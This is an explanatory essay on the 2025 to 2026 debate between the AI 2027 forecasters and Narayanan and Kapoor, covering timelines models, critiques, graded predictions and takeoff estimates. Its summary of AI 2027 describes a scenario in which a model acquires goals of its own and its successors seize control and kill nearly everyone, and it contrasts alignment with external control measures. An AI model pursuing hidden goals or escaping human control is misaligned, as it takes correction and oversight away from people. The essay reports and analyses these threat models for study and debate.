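# The debate between the authors of AI 2027 and the authors of AI as Normal Technology, 2025 to 2026

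## Two essays of April 2025 and the exchanges that followed

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, two long essays on the future of artificial intelligence, appeared twelve days apart in April 2025, and their authors have argued with each other in public ever since. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research and, during 2027, surpass people at every task. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity or the internet did, and to take decades to do so.

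Neither essay was a response to the other, though readers paired them. Narayanan and Kapoor had timed theirs for a symposium held by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which published it. They called the close publication dates a coincidence in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a September 2025 post in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology.

### The authors

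Daniel Kokotajlo worked on the governance team at OpenAI, where he wrote internal reports on how a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely, human-level AI) might unfold. He left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). He was already known among people who work on AI safety for his 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. He founded the AI Futures Project, a small research group in California, to write a sequel.

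His co-authors came from forecasting and policy. Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, where people forecast the probabilities of world events. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, which advises American policymakers, and Romeo Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard. Scott Alexander, a physician better known for his blog, Astral Codex Ten, volunteered part-time and rewrote the group's material as a story, which probably accounts for a good part of its readership.

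Arvind Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton University and directs its Center for Information Technology Policy. Sayash Kapoor was a doctoral candidate there when *AI as Normal Technology* came out. They were already known for *AI Snake Oil*, a newsletter and then a 2024 book about exaggerated claims for AI. In September 2025 they renamed the newsletter after the essay.

### The story in AI 2027

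The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. In mid-2025 the first AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, go on sale as personal assistants. They find few regular users, though coding agents do better. OpenBrain builds enormous datacentres and trains a model called Agent-1 with about 200 times the computation used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. It intends to use Agent-1 mainly for AI research.

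Kokotajlo and colleagues measure how much AI speeds up AI research with an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain, the fictional company in their scenario, makes as much research progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier accounts for the time experiments take to run as well as the AI's own speed. It covers only improvements in algorithms, which they estimate make up about half of current AI progress; the other half comes from more computing power. In the scenario, Agent-1 brings the multiplier to 1.5 in early 2026, and Agent-2 raises it to 3 by January 2027. Agent-2 is then nearly as good as the best human experts at designing and running experiments, but only as good as a below-average OpenBrain scientist at "research taste", or choosing which experiments are worth running.

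AI 2027 then describes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems that do AI research produce better AI systems, which do the research even faster. Once the AIs can do the whole research process, they soon reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans across nearly all cognitive work. The period from roughly human-level research ability to superintelligence is called "takeoff", and people call it fast if it lasts months or a few years. In the scenario, takeoff begins and ends within 2027. For most of that year the outside world looks much as before, because the change is happening within a few companies, and the economy is transformed only in 2028.

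In AI 2027, American fear of losing the race to China counts against every proposal to slow down. Export controls on chips leave China with about 12 percent of the world's AI-relevant computing power, and its leading company, DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain. In mid-2026 the Chinese leadership begins to nationalise AI research and gathers its chips at the country's largest nuclear power plant. Its intelligence services plan to steal OpenBrain's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They expect to manage this only once, so they have to decide whether to take Agent-1 or wait for a better model.

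The ending depends on alignment, which means training an AI so that its behaviour fits the values and intentions of the people responsible for it. OpenBrain writes down the goals and rules it wants its models to follow and trains them on the document. It can check whether the training worked only by watching how the models behave. Late in 2027 its researchers find evidence that their newest model has goals of its own, and the scenario splits into two endings. In the "race" ending the company, with DeepCent close behind, keeps using the model, and its successors take control and kill nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending the company withdraws the model and rebuilds from systems whose reasoning people can read, and a small number of people stay in charge. The forecasters wrote the race ending first, then added the other to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises, but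 they recommend neither. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

The title *AI 2027* has caused a good deal of confusion. The forecasters thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI to arrive (the mode), but their medians, the dates by which they thought it as likely as not to have arrived, were later. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), a joint statement that both camps published in November 2025, gives medians for "strong AGI", defined as AI that learns, adapts, acts alone and coordinates at least as well as top humans, and does so faster and more cheaply.

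| Author | Median when *AI 2027* appeared | Median in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | 2030 |
| Lifland | 2031 | 2035 |
| Larsen | 2031 | 2033 |

Within the group, Kokotajlo's own forecast was closest to the scenario's timeline. In November 2024, on the Undark podcast episode *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?*, he gave an even chance of AGI by the end of 2027. Lifland explained in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began to write. He added that a vague story is more likely to come true, but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to examine.

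AI 2027 itself contains a second caution. Up to the end of 2026, the forecasters were mostly extending existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. Beyond that, they were guessing at how AI would affect AI research, and they thought AI could plausibly progress from the level of a research engineer to superhuman up to five times slower or faster than in the story.

### What "normal technology" means

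Narayanan and Kapoor use their title, "AI as Normal Technology", to describe today's AI as a tool and to predict that it will remain a tool under human control for the foreseeable future. They also use it to prescribe that people treat AI as they have treated other powerful general-purpose technologies, rather than build policy around the arrival of something like a new species. The AI 2027 forecasters accept the description, since they agree in the joint statement that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. They dispute the prediction and the prescription.

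The prediction rests on a four-stage account of how any technology comes to affect society, which Narayanan and Kapoor adapted from the classic theory of the diffusion of innovations. For each stage, Narayanan's World Bank slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example, the kind of evidence that measures it, and some of the factors that slow it.

| Stage | Example | Evidence | What slows it |
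|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers herd around popular ideas |
| Products and applications | An AI code editor | Studies of how much the product helps | A capable model may still be unreliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation of software | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms must change |

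Narayanan explained the last row, which is the least obvious, in a June 2025 debate, Bankless' *Runaway Superintelligence or Normal Technology?* (2025). Software firms now write a program once and sell it to hundreds of customers, because writing it is expensive. If AI made it cheap, a firm might write software for one company, one team or even one person, and engineers would mainly find out what the client wants. He expected this kind of change to take a couple of decades even if AI gained the coding ability early, since people would first have to work out what a software company is for.

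People often use "deployment" and "diffusion" to mean the same thing. Here, deployment means making a capability available in a product, which a company with a popular chatbot can do for hundreds of millions of people in a day. Diffusion means that people and organisations change how they work to make serious use of the capability. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that deployment is now close to instant. They claim that diffusion takes decades, and many objections to that claim are actually about deployment.

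In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, AI does good and harm when people use it, many steps after it is developed in the laboratory, and institutions have a chance to intervene at each step. They therefore emphasize control, meaning safeguards outside the model such as monitoring, auditing and limits on access. If a bank uses an AI agent to process payments, alignment would mean training the agent not to try to move money improperly. Control would mean requiring a person to approve any transfer above a certain sum, a rule that should hold whatever goals the agent has learned.

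The word "normal" misled people, and much of the September guide tries to correct the misunderstanding. Narayanan and Kapoor do not mean mundane or predictable. Cars and social media had effects that nobody foresaw, and they count the harm that flattering chatbots have done to some users as an early case of the same thing with AI. Nor do they claim that AI capabilities are about to plateau. They expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, interest in their essay surged, and they told the new converts that they might have misunderstood it. By the same reasoning, a breakthrough should not count against their thesis. This makes the thesis hard to test against news from the laboratories, though they say in a footnote to the guide that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

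Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the label of sceptics. They say the effects they expect AI to have on work are towards the aggressive end of what labour economists expect. They also say that "AI as Technology" would have been a plainer title, but that it would not have signalled their opposition to the belief in coming superintelligence.

The two texts make their authors' views look somewhat further apart than they are. Narayanan and Kapoor set out to describe their median outcome, while AI 2027 describes its forecasters' most likely year, which was earlier than their medians. A fair comparison would put AI as Normal Technology next to a story called something like "AI 2030". The two sides would still be decades apart, and they would still disagree about what happens once AI can do AI research.

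### The exchanges, 2024 to 2026

Kokotajlo and Narayanan had debated before either essay was published, in an Undark podcast episode that came out on November 11, 2024. The hosts, Brooke Borel and Anna Rothschild, presented an interview with each man and then a conversation between the two. Kokotajlo put the chance that AI kills everyone at about 20 percent and the chance of some sort of catastrophe at about 70 percent. Narayanan answered no to the question in the episode's title. He said people had been predicting for seventy years that AGI was imminent and had always been wrong. When the two spoke together, Kokotajlo proposed that each describe the future he expected until their accounts diverged. He began by sketching what became the plot of *AI 2027*.

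After the essays appeared, the authors argued mostly in spoken debates. Kapoor debated Lifland and, separately, Kokotajlo. On June 4, 2025, Kokotajlo and Narayanan met again on Limitless, a podcast from the makers of Bankless. Kokotajlo again asked for a rival scenario. Narayanan replied that 2027 would look more or less like 2025, and that any one story about later decades would be just one of a very wide range of possible futures. Kokotajlo agreed with him about 2027. (The Bankless transcript swaps the speaker labels "Arvind" and "Daniel".) Narayanan also debated Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for her forecasts of AI progress, in the *Asterisk* magazine piece *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Cotra did not co-write *AI 2027*, but Narayanan and Kapoor count her among those who hold the superintelligence worldview.

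The forecasters' written answer came in the summer of 2025, with Alexander as its author: AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He called the main disagreement paradigmatic, since his group expected recursive self-improvement to begin within two to ten years and to sweep most of the essay's objections aside. He then argued against six theses that he found in it:

- advanced AI will be slow to diffuse;
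- strict speed limits hold back AI progress;
- superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible;
- control is enough without alignment;
- policymakers can set some risks apart as "speculative" and give them low priority;
- nobody should prepare for risks that are not yet close.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the guide on September 9, 2025, but declined to answer the list point by point. They wrote that Alexander's cruxes were not theirs and that by answering each one they would only talk past him in turn. They did address recursive self-improvement, the speed of diffusion, and whether AI can far outperform trained people at forecasting and persuasion. For the rest, they preferred moderated conversation, and by then they had tried this eight to ten times in a year with people who held the opposing view.

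The joint statement came out of an earlier meeting of that kind, a two-day workshop held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended. They looked for strong disagreements about the near term and, to their surprise, found none. Carlini wrote a first draft of what they agreed on and reworked it with Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor. Asterisk published it on November 12, 2025.

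Kapoor and Kokotajlo appeared together again in June 2026 at Hard Fork Live, an event held by the New York Times technology podcast Hard Fork. Narayanan and Kapoor have been expanding their essay into a book, which they planned to finish in late 2026 and publish in 2027.

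## Dated scenarios as a way to forecast AI, and how AI 2027 has scored

Kokotajlo has asked Narayanan more than once for a rival scenario because of how the forecasters work. They write one detailed scenario, compare it with what happened, and then move their predicted dates earlier or later.

### Why the forecasters write stories

Lifland explained on AXRP why the group wrote a scenario. He said that people who warned of an AI takeover had rarely worked out what one would look like from beginning to end. The group also expected more readers to finish a story than an abstract argument.

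On the large questions, such as the date and whether the AIs turn out misaligned, the group wrote what it thought most likely. For much of the rest, it had to pick one possibility, and Lifland recalled giving the particular goals the AIs acquire in the story perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance. But a story that always follows the likeliest event each month will never include an extraordinary event with a 3 percent monthly chance, even though that event has about a 52 percent chance of happening at least once in two years. Lifland thinks the group probably included too few such events.

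The year 2027 came from Kokotajlo's judgement. In early 2024, when drafting began, he thought AI systems were already very good at most things except work that takes many steps, and that companies had barely begun to train them for it. He also knew of no benchmark that looked likely to remain unbeaten beyond 2027. The numerical timelines forecast came later and mostly explained the group's reasoning. By then, moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have required extensive rewriting.

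Kokotajlo had used the method before, in his 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander claimed that Kokotajlo "got it all right" and then listed exceptions. The essay predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened earlier, in late 2022. It also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not appear.

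In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor draw a different lesson from the same essay, which is that people can foresee the development of AI better than its effects. They grant that the essay's technical predictions were remarkably accurate, but say its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction. Kokotajlo conceded this in a podcast discussion with one of them. The distinction matters for *AI 2027* because its plot depends on how governments, companies and the public react as well as on what the models can do.

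### The objection that scenarios belong to one worldview

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to scenario forecasting itself. They regard the normal-technology view and the expectation of superintelligence as two worldviews, each with its own assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence, and they think scenario forecasting makes sense only if one expects superintelligence. A writer can follow events month by month if AI speeds up AI research inside a few companies, but not if the outcome depends on what millions of people and institutions decide to do with AI. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about how to prepare for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers.

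The AI 2027 forecasters consider the lack of a rival scenario a defect. They have asked for one set in 2035, 2045, or whatever year AI will have transformed the world by, but have not received one.

The complaint is partly fair, because a view that names no dates is hard to prove wrong, and its holders cannot learn from getting a date wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people disagree even about things they could observe now, such as how fast AI is spreading, so measuring the present better should come before making more predictions. They are trying to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that evaluates AI agents, into an early warning of when agents cross thresholds that matter in practice.

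Their objection is strongest against the later chapters of *AI 2027*. The early chapters contain a fair number of figures, such as a company's revenue or a model's score on a test, that mean the same thing in either worldview and that anyone can check.

### From task length to a date

The timelines forecast published with *AI 2027* starts from work by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and tests which tasks an AI can complete. An AI with an 80 percent "time horizon" of one hour succeeds on 80 percent of the tasks that take people an hour. METR found that time horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, and about every three and a half months since 2024, though the faster rate was based on few data points.

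Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, extended this trend until it reached a "superhuman coder". By this they meant an AI that can do any coding task in AI research, cheaply enough for a company to run 30 copies for each of its human research engineers on 5 percent of its computing power. Each copy must also finish its tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. Their main inputs were these:

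| Input | Central estimate | 80 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent time horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes | None given |
| Time horizon needed, Lifland | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years |
| Time horizon needed, Jurkovic | 1.5 months | 16 hours to 2 years |
| Time for the first doubling | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months |
| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months |
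| Lead of companies' internal models over public ones | 1.2 months | 0.25 to 6 months |

Lifland's ten-year figure is so high partly because METR's test tasks are tidier than real work, so an AI might manage a very long test task before it can manage a much shorter real one.

The forecast also depends on the shape of the curve. Lifland gave a 45 percent chance to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, and 45 percent to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. He gave the remaining 10 percent to growth that slows down. Jurkovic gave the three possibilities 50, 40 and 10 percent, respectively.

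The choice of curve makes a large difference. Suppose the time horizon has to double N times and the first doubling takes T months. Exponential growth gets there in N × T months. With doublings that shrink by 10 percent, the time is T × (1 − 0.9^N) ÷ 0.1. If a year of work is 2,000 hours, the central estimates give the following, before any of the other adjustments:

| Time horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Exponential | Each doubling 10 percent shorter |
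|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (250 hours) | About 10 | 45 months, to the end of 2028 | 29 months, to August 2027 |
| 10 years (20,000 hours) | About 16 | 73 months, to spring 2031 | 37 months, to spring 2028 |

Lifland and Jurkovic's disagreement about the goal makes a difference of more than two years on the exponential curve and eight months on the superexponential one.

The model then adds the time needed to make the AI fast and cheap, subtracts the lead that internal models have over public ones, and assumes that the remaining progress speeds up as improving AIs help with the research. It repeats the calculation many times with values drawn from the ranges. Both forecasters' median date for a superhuman coder was in 2027, and Lifland's 80 percent range ran from 2025 to 2039.

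A second method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which METR has compared AI systems with human experts. Lifland and Jurkovic expected an AI to match the best human experts on these tasks in about 2026. They then estimated how long AI would take to close each remaining gap between such a test and real work. Lifland estimated that, at the 2024 pace of progress, AI would need 18 months to handle longer tasks, 6 to work without ready-made feedback, 3 to handle large, complicated codebases, and similar or smaller amounts of time for the other gaps. This method gave medians of 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic.

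Professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch also used the second method, and their median was 2032. They agreed with the list of gaps but thought several were much wider. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* explains why FutureSearch thinks an AI could master RE-Bench and still be very far from a superhuman coder.

After allowing for what the models left out, the forecasters gave final median dates for the superhuman coder of 2030 (Lifland), 2028 (Jurkovic) and 2033 (FutureSearch).

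### Why growth should be faster than exponential

Lifland's main argument is that time horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially. He expects that an AI will one day beat the best person at practically every task, however long. Such an AI would have no task length at which it starts to fail, so its time horizon would be infinite, which exponential growth never reaches.

He also argues that a fivefold increase in task length requires fewer new skills when the tasks are already long. An AI must learn many new things to get from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks. But an AI that can do hundred-year tasks can already plan, notice its mistakes and change course, so it needs to learn little more to do five-hundred-year tasks.

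Both arguments are about the long run, and neither determines how sharply the curve should bend over the next two or three years. In the 2025 model, the 10 percent figure set that. Lifland said on AXRP that the group had chosen the figure crudely, because it seemed roughly reasonable.

### titotal's critique and Lifland's reply

*A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (June 19, 2025) mainly criticizes that figure. It reports what a computational physicist with the pen name titotal found by going through the forecast's code.

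The problem is the formula for shrinking doublings. As N grows, 0.9^N falls towards zero, so the total time can never exceed T ÷ 0.1, which is 45 months when T is 4.5. The curve therefore reaches infinity around the end of 2028, whatever the starting and required time horizons. titotal pointed out that even with a starting horizon of a nanosecond and a required horizon of a trillion years, the formula would produce a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. A Reddit user had earlier cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave a median of 2035.

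titotal accepted that a formula which breaks down eventually can still be a fair approximation for a few years, but wanted strong evidence for such an odd one and found little. The recent speed-up in METR's data might be a one-time gain from a new kind of training. Long tasks might be especially hard for language models, which learn from examples, because there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short ones. The forecasters had also argued that companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal showed that this would make recent progress look faster than it was, so it counted against them. And although the shrink rate was among the most influential numbers in the model, the simulation had treated it as certain.

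Lifland checked titotal's critique for factual errors before it appeared. He agreed to remove the argument about release dates, and his revised model allowed for uncertainty in the shrink rate. The forecasters also admitted that a graph they had circulated did not show a typical run of their model. But Lifland still thought the model was the least bad one available, and he asked which better one titotal had in mind.

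Other readers disagreed about how much this mattered. In *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, one commentator thanked titotal for the substance of the critique but thought titotal sometimes went too far in demanding that every curve closely match past data. In *The practical value of flawed models*, another said they had already set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero when they tried the code, because the curve looked suspect.

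titotal's point about the formula seems to me decisive against reading the 2025 model as independent evidence for 2027. Lifland came close to conceding as much in 2026, when AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, asked whether someone with different intuitions could fit the same data and put the infinite point in 2045. Lifland called this an unavoidable problem until people agree on a trend to extend and on what level of it would count as full automation.

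### The revisions

Updates to the model in May 2025 moved Lifland's median for a superhuman coder from 2027 to 2029 on the first method and from 2028 to 2030 on the second. Lifland and Jurkovic later reported that a programming error had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder, making the median about nine months too early.

The AI Futures Project replaced the model altogether in December 2025. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model did, largely because it projects that AI will speed up research less before that point. The old model assumed that if AI made researchers twice as productive, software would improve twice as fast, which ignored that discoveries tend to get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. The new model includes that effect, and it measures progress against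 computing power and better algorithms instead of time. Lifland still expects faster-than-exponential growth, now giving it a probability of about 90 percent, with a wide range for how much faster.

The new model also has a new target, the "automated coder", and anyone comparing the forecasters' dates has to keep three milestones apart:

| Milestone | Meaning | Medians |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does all coding in AI research, with 30 copies per engineer, each 30 times faster | April 2025: Lifland 2030, Jurkovic 2028 |
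| Automated coder | A company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | January 2026: Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland early 2032. April 2026: Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 |
| Strong AGI | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | April 2025: Kokotajlo 2028, Lifland 2031. November 2025: Kokotajlo 2030, Lifland 2035 |

Several newspapers, including the Guardian, overstated the delay in the forecasts by comparing the old most likely year with a new median, as the forecasters complained in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The post also lists their medians for AGI over the years. Kokotajlo's was about 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by November 2020. It reached 2027 in late 2022 and stayed there until February 2025. Lifland's moved from 2060 in 2021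 to 2031 in April 2025. The delays of 2025 were small compared with these earlier shifts toward nearer dates.

In spring 2026 the forecast dates moved closer again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change to newer METR data and the sudden popularity of coding agents. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one year. The median forecasts for AGI moved about a year and a half earlier.

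An August 2026 update from AI Futures Project moved the forecast dates slightly earlier again and made the model less dependent on time horizons. It added two other ways to estimate when an automated coder will arrive. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the forecasters prefer, extrapolates "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

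For the uplift method, Kokotajlo estimated that AI then made engineers twice as fast (an uplift of 2), that the part of the uplift above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in spring 2028. The result depends heavily on the present uplift, which nobody knows well. A METR study had found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. An April survey of Anthropic staff gave an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, the automated coder would arrive in spring 2029 if the present uplift is 1.2, and in autumn 2027 if it is 4.

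Kokotajlo was somewhat encouraged that all three methods gave similar dates. The agreement probably justifies only a little encouragement, since the same few people supplied the estimates for each method. The forecasters wrote that they might have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views.

### Grading the 2025 predictions

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (early 2026) compared the first months of the scenario with events. For each numerical prediction, it calculated the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario. If the scenario had a quantity rising by ten points over some period and it rose by five, the pace was 50 percent. The forecasters sorted 15 such predictions into categories and averaged across the categories, which gave a pace of roughly 65 percent.

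| Measure | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems | 85 percent by mid-2025 | 74.5 percent |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

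The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose 2.5 points from about 72 percent, while AI 2027 had predicted a rise of 13 points. Computing power mostly kept pace with the scenario, as did METR's time horizon, which grew at 1.04 times the rate in a typical model run that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027. It grew at only 0.66 times the rate in the forecasters' original published graph, which contained an error.

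Most of the descriptive predictions also held up. Companies started selling AI agents for everyday errands, but few people used them regularly. Coding agents began to change programmers' work.

The authors graded their own predictions, though they published the calculations. The headline figure also depends on the averaging method. Counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. The authors preferred the lower headline figure because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they thought was weaker evidence of how capable AI was becoming.

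Other forecasters made some of the same errors. Participants in a survey on AI progress in 2025 expected a score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81 percent. They also predicted only about half of the AI companies' combined revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* advises forecasters as a group not to change their views much in response to overshooting. It adds that two people can expect the same test scores and still have very different timelines if one thinks the tests are a weaker measure of real ability.

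In their August 2026 update, the forecasters estimated that progress was running at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. At 75 percent, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 percent in early 2028. The rise from their earlier estimate of 65 percent is hard to interpret because they had dropped some older predictions, including those for mid-2025 test scores, which had gone badly. They also recorded three clear misses. As far as they could tell, China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort. Survey results on how much the public cares about AI had hardly changed, and security at the leading companies fell short of the level in the scenario.

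### Newman's argument about the research speed-up

Steve Newman, who writes the newsletter Second Thoughts, thought the 65 percent average obscured the most important number. The plot of *AI 2027* depends on AI speeding up AI research. The forecasters themselves scored that speed-up at only 17 percent, which Newman took to mean 17 percent of the predicted level. He thought the average came largely from measures like test scores and datacentre construction, which are weaker evidence of what AI can do in practice.

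Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments. Kokotajlo said the speed-up had been growing about as fast as they expected, but from a lower starting point than they had believed. An example with invented numbers shows how this could produce such a low score. Suppose the forecasters thought AI was multiplying the speed of research by 1.2 in April 2025 and expected 1.5 by the time of grading. They later decide the true figures were 1.0 in April 2025 and 1.25 at grading. The speed-up has grown by 0.25, close to the 0.3 they expected. But measured from their original starting point of 1.2, it has grown by only 0.05, a sixth of what they predicted.

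Lifland gave the same explanation but described the figure as a pace "17% slower" than predicted, which does not fit Kokotajlo's account or the low score. Both men also pointed to revenue, which by then was further ahead of the scenario. Newman accepted the clarification and corrected his article. He replied that the revenue was enormous for such a young technology but still small for systems as capable as their test scores suggested.

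The forecasters' answer rules out the most damaging reading of the 17 percent, but much of Newman's point stands. They had overestimated how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025, and by the end of the year it was helping about as much as they had originally thought it was at the start. The scenario is about AI research accelerating itself, and that acceleration was therefore most of a year behind. The acceleration is also what the forecasters can measure least well. METR's first controlled trial, which found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, came out only after *AI 2027*. Filan, who worked at METR when he interviewed Lifland, said that METR could no longer properly measure how much AI helped because nobody wanted to work without it.

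These grades are also limited in what they can settle because, as one of Newman's readers remarked, *AI 2027* contains two stories, steady progress until early 2027 and then a sudden leap, and success with the first does not imply the second. Newman had written that the rival views do not diverge in their predictions until strong AGI arrives. Lifland objected that useful evidence would appear before then, though it would take care to interpret and people might not change their minds without something more obvious. Newman then changed his wording to say that the views do not diverge "much". In their first grading, the forecasters had guessed that even at the end of 2026 it would be difficult to be highly confident whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

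## Whether AI that automates AI research leads to superintelligence

*AI 2027* bases its leap to superintelligence on a second forecast, *Takeoff Forecast*, which begins where the timelines forecast ends. In it, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assume that a company has a superhuman coder in March 2027, and their median estimate is that the company then needs about a year to reach superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will soon take over AI research in the way this forecast requires, and they deny that superintelligence would follow if it did.

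### The four milestones

The forecast covers only improvements in software, meaning better algorithms and data, and holds the computing power for training fixed. A company can use a better algorithm almost immediately, but better chips take a long time to design and manufacture.

Kokotajlo and Lifland place two milestones between the superhuman coder and superintelligence. A superhuman AI researcher does everything the best human AI researcher does, including choosing experiments, and is as fast and numerous as the superhuman coder. A superintelligent AI researcher is better than the superhuman AI researcher by twice the margin between the company's best researcher and its median one.

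AI 2027 estimates how long people would need to cross each gap without AI's help. It then shortens that time using the AI R&D progress multiplier, which grows as the gap closes.

| Milestone | Research speed-up | Time to the next milestone, people alone | Time with AI's help | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years, with a 15 percent chance of no gap at all | 4 months | March 2027 (assumed) |
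| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | 4 months | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | 2 months | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | | | April 2028 |

A formula reproduces most of the fourth column. If people alone would need H years to cross a gap, and the multiplier climbs exponentially from a to b across the gap, crossing it takes H × (1/a − 1/b) ÷ ln(b/a) years. For the 19-year gap, that is 19 × (1/25 − 1/250) ÷ ln(10), or 0.3 years.

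The ranges around these medians are very wide. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80 percent range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100, and they thought people working without AI might need anywhere from 2.4 to a million years to cross the last gap. The FutureSearch forecasters expected the first two gaps to take about a year and a half in total, roughly twice as long as Kokotajlo and Lifland expected.

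### Where the speed-ups come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster but research only five times faster, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, discuss the results and decide what to try next. Most of the gain would come from wasting less computing power. The company could give all its chips to its most valuable project for a while, because that team would no longer leave them idle while it wrote code. It could also run smaller experiments, catch bugs before they ruined a run, and stop a run as soon as the result was clear. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed a factor for each of these, allowed for blind spots that copies of one AI would share, and multiplied to get 5.8, which they lowered to 5.

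The same procedure gave 417 for the superhuman AI researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought this was too high and relied on two other methods. In the first, they imagined everyone at the company working 30 times faster. Each person would then have a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of work, and Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed, partly from informal polls, that this would cut the gain from 30 to about 7. They then tripled that for having 30 times as many workers, multiplied it by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best researcher, and roughly halved it for the loss of diversity, which gave 26. The second method started from interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies, whose answers to a similar question averaged about 5. Two adjustments raised this to 24.

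Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that the two results were so close, but both methods use the same factor of 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best. That factor comes from a survey of eight of their friends who work or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The next speed-up, for AIs far better than any human researcher, also relies on those eight people's impressions of their colleagues. Their median answer was that a company whose researchers all had the best research taste would progress 3.25 times faster than one whose researchers all had median taste. A superintelligent researcher is by definition better than the best person by twice the gap between the best and the median. Squaring 3.25 gives about 10, which raises the estimated speed-up from 25 to 250.

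The forecast also allows for discoveries getting harder. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that automating the company's median researcher would take ten years of research effort at the 2025 level, and that matching its best would take five more. That would raise total effort by half, from 10 years to 15. The gap from there to a superintelligent researcher is twice as large, so effort must grow by half twice, from 15 years to about 34, which adds the 19 years.

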